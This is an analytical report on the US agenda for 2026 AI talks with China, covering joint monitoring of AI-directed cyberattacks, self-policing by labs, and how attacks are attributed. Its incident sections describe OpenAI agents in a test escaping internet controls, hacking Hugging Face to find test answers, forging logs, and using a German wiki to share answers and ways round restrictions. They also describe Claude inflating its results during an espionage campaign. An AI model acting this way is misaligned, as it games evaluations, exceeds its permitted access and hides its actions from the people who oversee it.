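# The US agenda for the September 2026 AI talks with China: joint monitoring of cyberattacks and self-policing by AI labs

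## How the two governments came to plan AI talks, 2024 to August 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a government forum on artificial intelligence (AI), around the time of President Xi Jinping's visit to President Donald Trump in Washington. Early that month Reuters reported that American officials wanted to raise two ideas. The two countries would cooperate in monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop advanced models, would "police themselves" and share information. Both ideas became known through anonymous sources, and no text of either has been made public. By November the public result was narrower, a channel through which either government can tell the other about a serious AI incident.

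Official talks on AI between the two countries had taken place only once before, in 2024, and had then lapsed for two years.

### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. In the spring of 2026, the most discussed example was the American lab Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit weaknesses in software that banks and governments rely on.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, software and networks to carry out a task in many steps, with little human direction. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* (2026), by Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi, gives the example of a largely autonomous spying campaign in which hackers affiliated with China used AI against 30 organisations and broke into several. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025.

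An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or "weights", so anyone can run or change it outside the developer's control. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for instance, posts models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, where programmers in any country can download copies that DeepSeek cannot take back.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger and more expensive one. A lab might send millions of questions to an American chatbot and train its own model on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

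### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese team came from six bodies, including the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the internet regulator. Yang Tao, the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs, led the team, according to the Chinese government's published summary of the meeting, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

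The American delegation wanted to discuss safety and raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), without saying publicly what misuse it meant. The Chinese delegation protested against American "restrictions and pressure". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) describes Washington's export controls on advanced chips and its curbs on investment in Chinese AI as the background to that complaint. It also notes that Beijing wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules for AI, which could sideline the United States.

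Both governments called the meeting constructive, but four people who attended described it less favorably to the *Los Angeles Times* for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, while the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

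The two governments produced one concrete statement in this period. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, after Trump had won the presidential election, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Sullivan told reporters that weekend that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement was a declaration of principle, and the readout contains no method for checking that either side keeps to it.

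The talks then stopped. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found it "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not much interested. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, also dates the standstill to Trump's return, saying that a second round never reached the agenda once he took office. Sullivan has an obvious interest in blaming the Trump team, and no second round had taken place in the eight months between Geneva and the inauguration either. He also concedes that Xi's government felt much less urgency than Biden's and expected the process to take a long time.

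### Mythos and the Beijing summit of May 2026

Washington became interested in talks again because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic released to a limited group of users in April 2026. The model exposed flaws that banks and other companies rushed to fix. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the leaders of the largest American banks, came away alarmed, and advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. After protests from Silicon Valley, the White House assured the industry that any such review would be voluntary. On 10 May, as Trump prepared to leave for Beijing, a senior official told reporters that the administration wanted a "channel of communication" with China on AI but had not decided what form it would take or how formal it would be.

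Chinese officials changed their minds too, for a different reason. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026) that they first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They later worried that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them, and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. Beijing, which had seen very little to gain from talks at Geneva, now had something to gain from rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

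Both capitals were divided over the idea. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, a Washington think tank, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because most of them saw AI as a race that one country would win outright. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought a channel would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

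Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. In a television interview on 14 May, Bessent gave the fullest account of what the two sides discussed on AI. He said the delegations would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). He added that China would not be discussing guardrails if the United States were not ahead, and that Washington would put American practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world". On the flight home, Trump said only that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

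Targeting non-state actors was shrewd because, as the Fudan researchers point out, it moved the discussion away from military and intelligence rivalry and towards a threat that both governments could admit to sharing. But it did not address the hardest part of the problem, which is that each government accuses the other of hacking. Trump told reporters that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had responded by bringing up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump said. Williams and Badgi call this a notable public concession, given that US intelligence agencies rank China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to the country. Any plan to monitor cyberattacks jointly would have to start from Trump's admission that both countries carry them out.

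The summit's main documents do not mention AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout of the 14 May talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), covers Taiwan, trade, Ukraine and the Middle East, but not AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's long account the next day, published in the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), also leaves it out. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May announces a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and the return of American beef to Chinese shops, but nothing on AI. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), a review of the American and Chinese documents for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, lists both boards among the outcomes but no AI dialogue.

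China officially confirmed the agreement on 19 May, and only because a state television reporter asked. The spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). He gave no date, agenda or names. A day later Williams and Badgi noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. The May agreement therefore rested on one sentence from a Chinese spokesman and some remarks to American reporters, and the "protocol" that Bessent had described did not appear in any document from either government. By contrast, the boards of trade and investment had names and stated purposes within three days of the summit.

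### Why a treasury secretary and a vice premier

Technology and foreign-policy officials held the Geneva meeting. Two years later, the officials who negotiate tariffs had taken over AI, with Bessent representing the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who had attended the talks between Trump and Xi in Beijing, representing China. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (Al Jazeera, 2026) describes the two teams as "top economic officials".

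Bessent's role followed largely from existing practice. One contributor to Sinica Podcast's *ACF Voices on the Trump-Xi Beijing Summit* (2026) judged that Treasury and other economic officials had led American diplomacy with China "almost entirely". The trade teams were also already discussing AI before the summit. David Sacks, who had run AI policy in the White House, left that post for an advisory role in March 2026, and the Fudan researchers think his departure partly explains why Bessent spoke for the administration on AI in Beijing. Mythos, too, had first alarmed Washington as a danger to banks, which are the Treasury's responsibility. In May Bessent's department was working with the 11 largest banks to patch their systems, with smaller ones to follow. He Lifeng was probably involved because he was already Bessent's counterpart in trade talks.

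Putting the trade negotiators in charge of AI talks has drawbacks. Chips are China's oldest grievance about AI, and they are outside Bessent's control. When an interviewer asked him about reports that Washington had cleared some ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, he said that he knew nothing about it and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. The arrangement also ties AI talks more closely to the wider relationship. A commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute, had already warned after Geneva that nobody could fully separate the two (RSIS, 2024). AI now shares a negotiation with rare earths and a trade truce due to expire on 10 November 2026, so a dispute over rare-earth magnets could delay talks about hacking.

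Three other officials, whose work is closer to AI, are involved from September. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In an April 2026 memorandum, his office accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them. Yin Hejun is China's minister of science and technology, and his ministry had sent officials to Geneva. Ding Xuexiang, China's first-ranking vice premier, outranks He Lifeng and sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the top leadership group of the Chinese Communist Party.

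### A date in September

Bessent had said in May that talks could start "within the next four to eight weeks". That period passed without a meeting, and on 9 July a group of former American officials argued at an Asia Society event in San Francisco that Washington should talk to China about AI even if the talks produced nothing else. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" and said it is how Americans learn where Chinese AI is going and what has failed there. She added that a country that shuts itself out loses the chance to understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

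Chu's argument answers critics like Blumenthal on their own terms, but it is a case for gathering intelligence. Chinese officials can make the same calculation about American labs, and a delegation that comes to learn the other side's weaknesses has good reason to say little about its own. The argument therefore supports holding meetings more than it supports the candid exchange about attacks and failures that the September proposals would need.

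Reuters reported on 21 July that the talks would be held in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th, citing five people familiar with the matter (republished by AsiaOne as *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026). Four of them said that Bessent would lead the American side, and three said that the agenda, location and other participants were still undecided. Neither government confirmed the report. When asked about it on Fox Business, Bessent instead complained that Americans were finding "watermarks" of their own models in Chinese ones, an accusation of distillation.

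The same report shows that the two governments had very different concerns. In May Bessent had said the purpose was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of later frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. Both governments were concerned about who gets access to dangerous models, but their concerns conflicted over open-weight models, which are available to everyone, including non-state actors. Chinese authorities were themselves considering curbs on foreign access to their country's most powerful models. The US administration was discussing voluntary safety standards with American labs and had announced no binding ones. It had also held off from adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, to avoid raising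 tensions.

Expectations for the talks were low. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. One of the Reuters sources said that China wanted technical rather than political discussions and would take another month to decide which officials from which ministries to send. That would put the decision in late August, about a month before Xi was due at the White House.

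## What Reuters reported in early September: the two American proposals

Bessent spoke about the plans on the record at the start of September, during a meeting of G20 finance ministers in Asheville, North Carolina. He expected AI to be on the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Washington, according to *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails*, a 2 September report by the Indian news agency IANS. Bessent had discussed AI only briefly with the Chinese delegation in Asheville because He Lifeng, China's "designate" for the subject, was not there.

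Two days later Reuters published the first details of what Washington meant to propose. In *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) reported from Beijing that the two governments were preparing for AI safety talks in the middle of the month. These would be their first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. Her main sources were two people briefed on the planning, who spoke anonymously and provided different details.

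| What Reuters reported | Who said it |
|---|---|
| Talks in mid-September, with Bessent leading the American side | Both main sources |
| The American agenda: monitoring of cyberattacks, self-policing by labs, fear of a Chinese Mythos, distillation | One of them |
| He Lifeng or Ding Xuexiang as possible Chinese lead; Kratsios and Yin Hejun as possible participants | The other |
| Agenda and participants still "in flux" | Both |
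| Chinese officials see the talks as a major result of the summit | Both, and a third person |
| Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, is sounding out the Chinese on American proposals | One person, and the text leaves unclear which |

Of the claims about the American plans, Bessent's role was the best supported. Four people had already named him as leader in the July report that AsiaOne republished, though some of them may also have been sources for the September report. The account of the agenda came from one person, and Chen does not report that the other main source confirmed it. That person may have been describing a settled American position or one of several drafts then circulating in the administration.

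Three people, the most for any claim in Reuters' reporting, told Chen that Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks in preparatory meetings. This is evidence that China wanted the talks, but it doesn't show that China wanted to discuss either American proposal.

### The wording

Chen described both proposals in a single sentence. Washington hoped to talk with Beijing about working together to monitor "AI-directed" cyberattacks. It had also "floated" the idea that labs in both countries should "police themselves" and exchange information, with the aim of preventing "AI-linked" attacks. Chen put only "police themselves" in quotation marks, so those are the only words that clearly came from the source. The rest is Chen's paraphrase of what one person said about a plan.

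As worded, the proposals committed Washington to very little. On monitoring, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation of an unstated kind, and a single conversation could have met that aim. On self-policing, "floated" normally means trying out an idea to see how others react. Chen does not say who heard it. Chinese officials had probably heard some version, since Mundie was already asking his Chinese contacts about American proposals, but it is unknown whether anyone had put the idea to the labs.

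Asking labs to police themselves would mean that they set their own safety and security rules and check their own compliance, with no government enforcement. This request was consistent with US policy elsewhere. At a G20 innovation summit that week, also in North Carolina, the United States urged members to avoid writing rules for AI, and China signed the resulting Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific regulation. At home, Trump had signed an executive order in June that set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release, but the government had not published the criteria. The administration was unlikely to offer China anything stricter than it was prepared to impose on American companies.

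"AI-directed" and "AI-linked" attacks also differ, and Chen defines neither term. An AI agent that chooses a target and breaks in on its own fits both descriptions. If a criminal uses a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email, the attack is linked to AI but directed by a person. Labs that had to share information about every case like this would be reporting a great deal of ordinary crime. The wording may vary only because a reporter was avoiding repetition, but anyone drafting an agreement would have to choose between the two terms.

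The monitoring proposal seems to be meant for governments, and the self-policing proposal for companies. The two could work together, because a lab can see how customers use the models it runs and could pass on warnings. That connection is an inference. Chen's source did not describe one or say how monitoring would work in practice.

### The rest of the American list

The same source said Washington also feared that a future Chinese model would match Mythos's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that it wanted to raise the alleged distillation of American models. In June, Kratsios had accused the Chinese lab Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help create its K3.

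Chinese companies had already unveiled what they called Mythos-like products in recent months. If the source was right that American officials feared a future model, they presumably did not think the existing products were as capable as their makers claimed.

The distillation complaint is hard to reconcile with the self-policing proposal, because Washington would be asking American labs to exchange security information with companies it accuses of copying their models. A useful warning about an attack often includes how the attacker got round a model's safeguards, which a rival or hacker would also want to know. An agreement could limit what labs disclose, but Chen's source mentioned no such limits.

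Chen described the proposals alongside two recent incidents. In July, nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and forged logs to cover their tracks. In the spring, another swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Chen does not present either incident as the source's reason for the proposals, but both help explain why an official would want some form of monitoring. Under such an arrangement, the United States might have had embarrassing news to share in the summer of 2026, because the agents in both cases ran on an American company's models.

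Two of the analysts Chen interviewed saw a practical case for talks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, and that the Chinese side worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, expected limited results but thought a channel in which both sides could "jointly monitor AI safety incidents" would be an important start. She was describing her own idea of a good outcome, which is broader than the American proposal because a safety incident need not be a cyberattack.

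### Who would speak for China, and who was carrying messages

Bessent had publicly named He Lifeng as China's designate days before, but Chen's second source still treated Ding Xuexiang as a possible alternative. Ding coordinates China's policies on technology, AI and semiconductors, so choosing him over He would have moved the talks away from the trade negotiators and closer to the officials who oversee Chinese labs. Reuters could not determine where the talks would be held or who else would attend.

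Mundie's role is less clear. He co-chairs an unofficial "Track II" dialogue on AI, in which private citizens from the two countries meet without speaking for their governments. Officials often use such people to test an idea before they have to defend it, and the self-policing proposal may have been raised this way. The two sides also discussed AI guardrails in Beijing the week before, according to a social media post by Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister. He described it as a "Track 1.5" meeting, which mixes officials with private experts.

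### The White House denial

News outlets that republished the Reuters story carried different versions of the administration's response. In the version on the Indian site ThePrint, Chen quoted a Treasury spokesperson as saying that the two sides "may meet in October" about AI. In the version on a radio station's website, Chen reported that a Treasury spokesperson said no meeting was planned. A third version, The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, published on 5 September, quotes a White House official as saying, "There is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September."

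The copies do not show the order in which Reuters issued these versions. Reuters probably added the White House sentence last, because that sentence also appears in its *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), which an Indian newspaper ran on 7 September.

The official denied a date but did not address the proposals. The Jerusalem Post also reported that the White House had declined to comment on the AI talks. The State Department did not respond to Reuters, nor did China's foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency or its internet regulator. So nobody in either government confirmed or denied to Reuters that the United States had proposed joint monitoring or self-policing.

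Bessent and He Lifeng met about two weeks later, on 20 September, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, and Bessent told reporters afterwards that the talks on trade and AI had been very successful, according to Cha Dae-woon (2026) in *US and China Tune Trade and AI Agenda Before Summit*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

The denial may still have been accurate when the official gave it. The word "currently" allows for a plan made the following week, and 20 September is a little late to count as the middle of the month. The official may also have thought of the New York meeting as trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, placed the exchanges within consultations on economic and trade issues. Even so, a meeting at which the treasury secretary discussed AI with China's designated official for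 AI was surely "AI-related". Most likely, the two governments were still settling the date on 4 September and the White House didn't want to commit to one.

Reuters' sources were right that Bessent would lead talks on AI before the summit, and they missed the date by only a few days, while the Treasury's suggestion of October was further off. The claim that the talks would deal exclusively with AI fits less well with Xinhua's description, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, a Fortune article (Roytburg, 2026), called the meeting the countries' first AI dialogue.

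None of this confirms the reported agenda, which came from one person. After the New York talks, Bessent announced that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). That proposal is related to joint monitoring, but telling another government about an incident takes much less cooperation than monitoring attacks together.

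### Nikkei's account

The Japanese business news outlet Nikkei Asia published its own report on Sunday 6 September, citing people familiar with the preparations. The technology news site TNW summarises it in *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Nikkei's sources were describing Xi's visit to the White House on 24 September, whereas Reuters had described separate talks before the visit. They said curbing AI-directed cyberattacks was at the top of the American list. Beijing wanted to use the same meeting to reopen the question of export controls on advanced chips, as its delegation had done in Geneva.

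Nikkei's report makes it more likely that cyberattacks were a priority for Washington, but it is weaker support for the specific proposals. Governments can try to curb attacks in many ways without joint monitoring, and TNW cites Reuters for the request that labs police themselves. Nikkei and Reuters may also have relied on some of the same people, since Mundie features in both accounts.

Nikkei attributed a more specific idea to Mundie than Reuters had, reporting that he was pitching a joint framework for monitoring AI agents' activity in real time to prevent attacks. According to TNW, he was acting on his own behalf, not the administration's. Reuters, however, reported that he was sounding out Chinese contacts on the American government's proposals. If both reports are right, Mundie was discussing his own plan and Washington's with much the same people, who may not always have known which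 one they were hearing. Some of what journalists were told was the American position on monitoring could have started with him, though neither account establishes that.

One of Nikkei's sources suggested that the Americans still had to persuade Beijing that China was vulnerable. At a recent meeting, American delegates warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, which censors the internet in China and blocks many foreign websites. "The Chinese leadership appears overly confident that their internet firewall protects them," the source said. Such confidence would give Beijing less reason to accept foreign involvement in monitoring its networks.

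Analysts who spoke to Nikkei doubted that much would come of the agenda. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had "very low" expectations and pointed to the number of grievances the United States wanted to air. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security saw some room for exchanging information about AI incidents. Triolo objected that the leading American labs take a harder line on China than the rest of their industry. Those labs make the models that matter most for self-policing, so the proposal would depend on the companies least inclined to cooperate.

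### What the reports leave open

Neither account identifies who would do the monitoring. Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies already track foreign hackers, but some of them also do the hacking, as Trump more or less acknowledged in May. Labs can monitor models running on their own computers, but not downloaded copies of open-weight models. Several of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

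It is just as unclear what they would look for. The arrangement might cover only criminals and runaway agents, in line with Bessent's remarks in May about non-state actors, or it might extend to spying campaigns like the one Anthropic disclosed. Somebody would also have to decide whether an intrusion was deliberate. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), published shortly before the New York meeting, lists among the open questions how to stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

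Chen's sentence also doesn't specify who would receive the information that labs share. It could mean that OpenAI would warn DeepSeek directly, that each lab would report to its own government and the governments would talk to each other, or that labs would share only with other labs in their own country. The choice affects how much a company would be willing to disclose. A lab might tell its own government about a flaw in its model long before it told a foreign competitor, and it would want to know whether its government planned to pass the warning on.

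Chen's source also did not mention any penalty, deadline or inspection for a lab that refused to take part or broke its own rules. Each government can pressure companies in its own country, but a request that labs "police themselves" would give neither government an agreed way to check whether the other country's labs were doing so.

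## Joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks: what it would involve

### The breach of Hugging Face

To monitor AI-directed cyberattacks together, the United States and China would first have to recognise when they were both seeing the same attack. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to recognise this, even though both were willing to cooperate.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had disabled some of their safeguards. On 8 July, agents built on the models began to get past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its production systems to look for them. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly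 over six days. About 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that programmers download from its site. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first public statement that the agents also got into accounts on four other services.

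Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but not which model the system used or who was responsible. It had already contacted the FBI, according to the AI news site The Decoder. On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the hackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about unusual activity on its own network, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out.

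OpenAI first said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its August report suggests that OpenAI learned of the attack after the victim did, even though it had the fullest records of it. The alert of 19 July concerned a different set of actions, against OpenAI's own systems. Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged agents probing the research network, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they closed the holes they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July.

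Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack, which American models had carried out. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu.

### The German wiki

The second incident began before the first but became known later. On 24 May, OpenAI's agents began writing to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were working on tests and used the wiki to exchange answers and ways round their restrictions, posting about 17,000 times. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

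Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. The incident became public on 4 September, after outside researchers searching the internet for signs of stray agents found the pages. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cited two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September but did not say when it had found out. If the June visitors were its staff, OpenAI had known for about eleven weeks before the incident became public.

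The incident did little harm to a nearly abandoned website, and whether it was a cyberattack is debatable. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions, and had historically handled misalignment "largely as a research question".

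An agreement limited to cyberattacks could therefore miss an incident like this one, although agents in both cases set up message boards to cheat on tests. The US government might not have known about it either. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) explains that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, whereas the European Union's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. Within days, researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more websites, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026).

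### Espionage with Claude

Neither of these incidents involved a government, unlike the spying campaign against about 30 organisations that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using its Claude model to break into organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and approved the important decisions, such as what to steal. Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its work.

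Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified victims "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities, then published its findings about two months after the first detection. It concluded "with high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. But The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company did not name the targets or explain how it had become aware of the hackers and identified them.

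China rejected the accusation the day after it appeared. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking and fights it under the law, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). Anthropic had withheld the details an outsider would need to check its conclusion, so Beijing could dismiss the report without answering it. Anthropic had good reasons to keep them private, since a hacker who knows how a lab detects misuse can avoid detection next time. Joint monitoring would face the same conflict between proving an attack and protecting detection methods in every serious case.

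### Why Washington feared a Chinese Mythos

The Claude hackers depended on an American company that could close their accounts, but a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos would end that dependence. American officials had taken Mythos seriously since before its release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was privately warning them that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, counted Mythos Preview's gain in cyber ability among the largest it had seen (UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*).

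People disagreed about how far Chinese labs trailed American ones. In June, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In July, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed well below the leading models on cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading American models 28.5, the trade publication TechInformed reported. The testers still judged K3 capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a target and a way in.

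Other researchers thought the gap had already closed in some areas. OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race* summarises their view that a new Zhipu model could match the latest American ones at finding security bugs but lagged on other tasks. Both findings can be true, because finding a bug is only one part of breaking into a network. Together they suggest that in September Washington was worried about something months away.

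Chinese officials, in turn, feared that the United States would use Mythos against them, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The founder of 360, a Chinese security company, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that could not remain in American hands alone, OODA Loop reported. Beijing was therefore likely to interpret an American request to discuss the danger of a Chinese equivalent as a request to stay behind the United States.

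### Who can see an attack

Attribution means finding out who is responsible for a cyberattack. Investigators usually start with the computers the attack came from and try to trace it to a person, then to whoever that person works for. When an AI agent carries out the attack, they also need to know which model it used and whether anybody told it to attack. At least four parties each hold some of the evidence.

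The lab that runs the model has the most evidence of a user's intent, because it has the user's instructions and the model's replies. It also has the account's details, including payment information and times of use. It could tell others which model the attacker used and what suspicious accounts have in common. But it sees only activity on its own service, as Anthropic acknowledged about Claude, and may not know whether an attempted break-in succeeded. It would want to withhold its detection methods, the weaknesses of its safeguards and its customers' private data.

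If the attacker runs the agent's software on rented machines, the cloud provider knows who pays for them and which other computers they contact, though it usually cannot read encrypted traffic. For example, about 98.5 percent of the edits to the German wiki came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud. This was consistent with the theory that OpenAI was responsible, because OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other companies. Microsoft could have looked up the customer. A provider will seldom do that for a foreign government without a legal order, partly because its other customers would worry that it might identify them too.

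The victim sees what the intruder did inside its network. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it could use to reconstruct the attack and list the stolen credentials. Security teams routinely share technical traces, such as the addresses an attacker used or the fingerprints of malicious files, because they help others block the same intruder. Victims are slower to reveal what they lost or which weakness let the attacker in. A Chinese victim would also face a legal barrier, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign police or courts without official approval.

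National cyber and intelligence agencies are best placed to link an attack to a government, because they can combine reports from many victims with what their own spies collect. But they are also the most secretive. If an American agency identified a Chinese hacking unit by breaking into its computers, it could not explain its evidence to Beijing without losing that access. Agencies do publish technical traces of attacks when it suits them. Lin (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission on China, cites a joint warning that American agencies and their partners issued in August 2025 about Chinese state hackers in networks worldwide. The agencies wrote it to help potential victims and to expose China, which is very different from sharing evidence with China.

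The two companies solved the Hugging Face case by combining two of these views. OpenAI had a list of stolen credentials, and Hugging Face could confirm that they were its own. For the same method to work between the US and China, an American lab would have to tell a Chinese organisation that it had found the organisation's passwords in its files, and the Chinese side would have to admit that they were genuine.

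In the least demanding form of joint monitoring, each government would collect technical traces from its own companies after an attack and exchange them with the other. Requests for help in particular cases would be harder, because someone would have to look up a customer on behalf of a rival power. Craig Mundie's idea of watching agents in real time would require a steady flow of information from the labs' usage records or from the networks on which agents operate. Neither government seems likely to allow the other that kind of access. The reporting does not show which of these forms Washington had in mind.

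### What open-weight models take away

All of this assumes the lab runs the model. When an attacker runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the developer has no account to close and no records to search. The British institute's report calls such copies "beyond monitoring" and notes that users can remove the safeguards. If the attacker owns the machines, there is no cloud provider to ask either. The victim's logs may not help. Hugging Face could not tell from its own whether its attacker was using a commercial service or a downloaded model.

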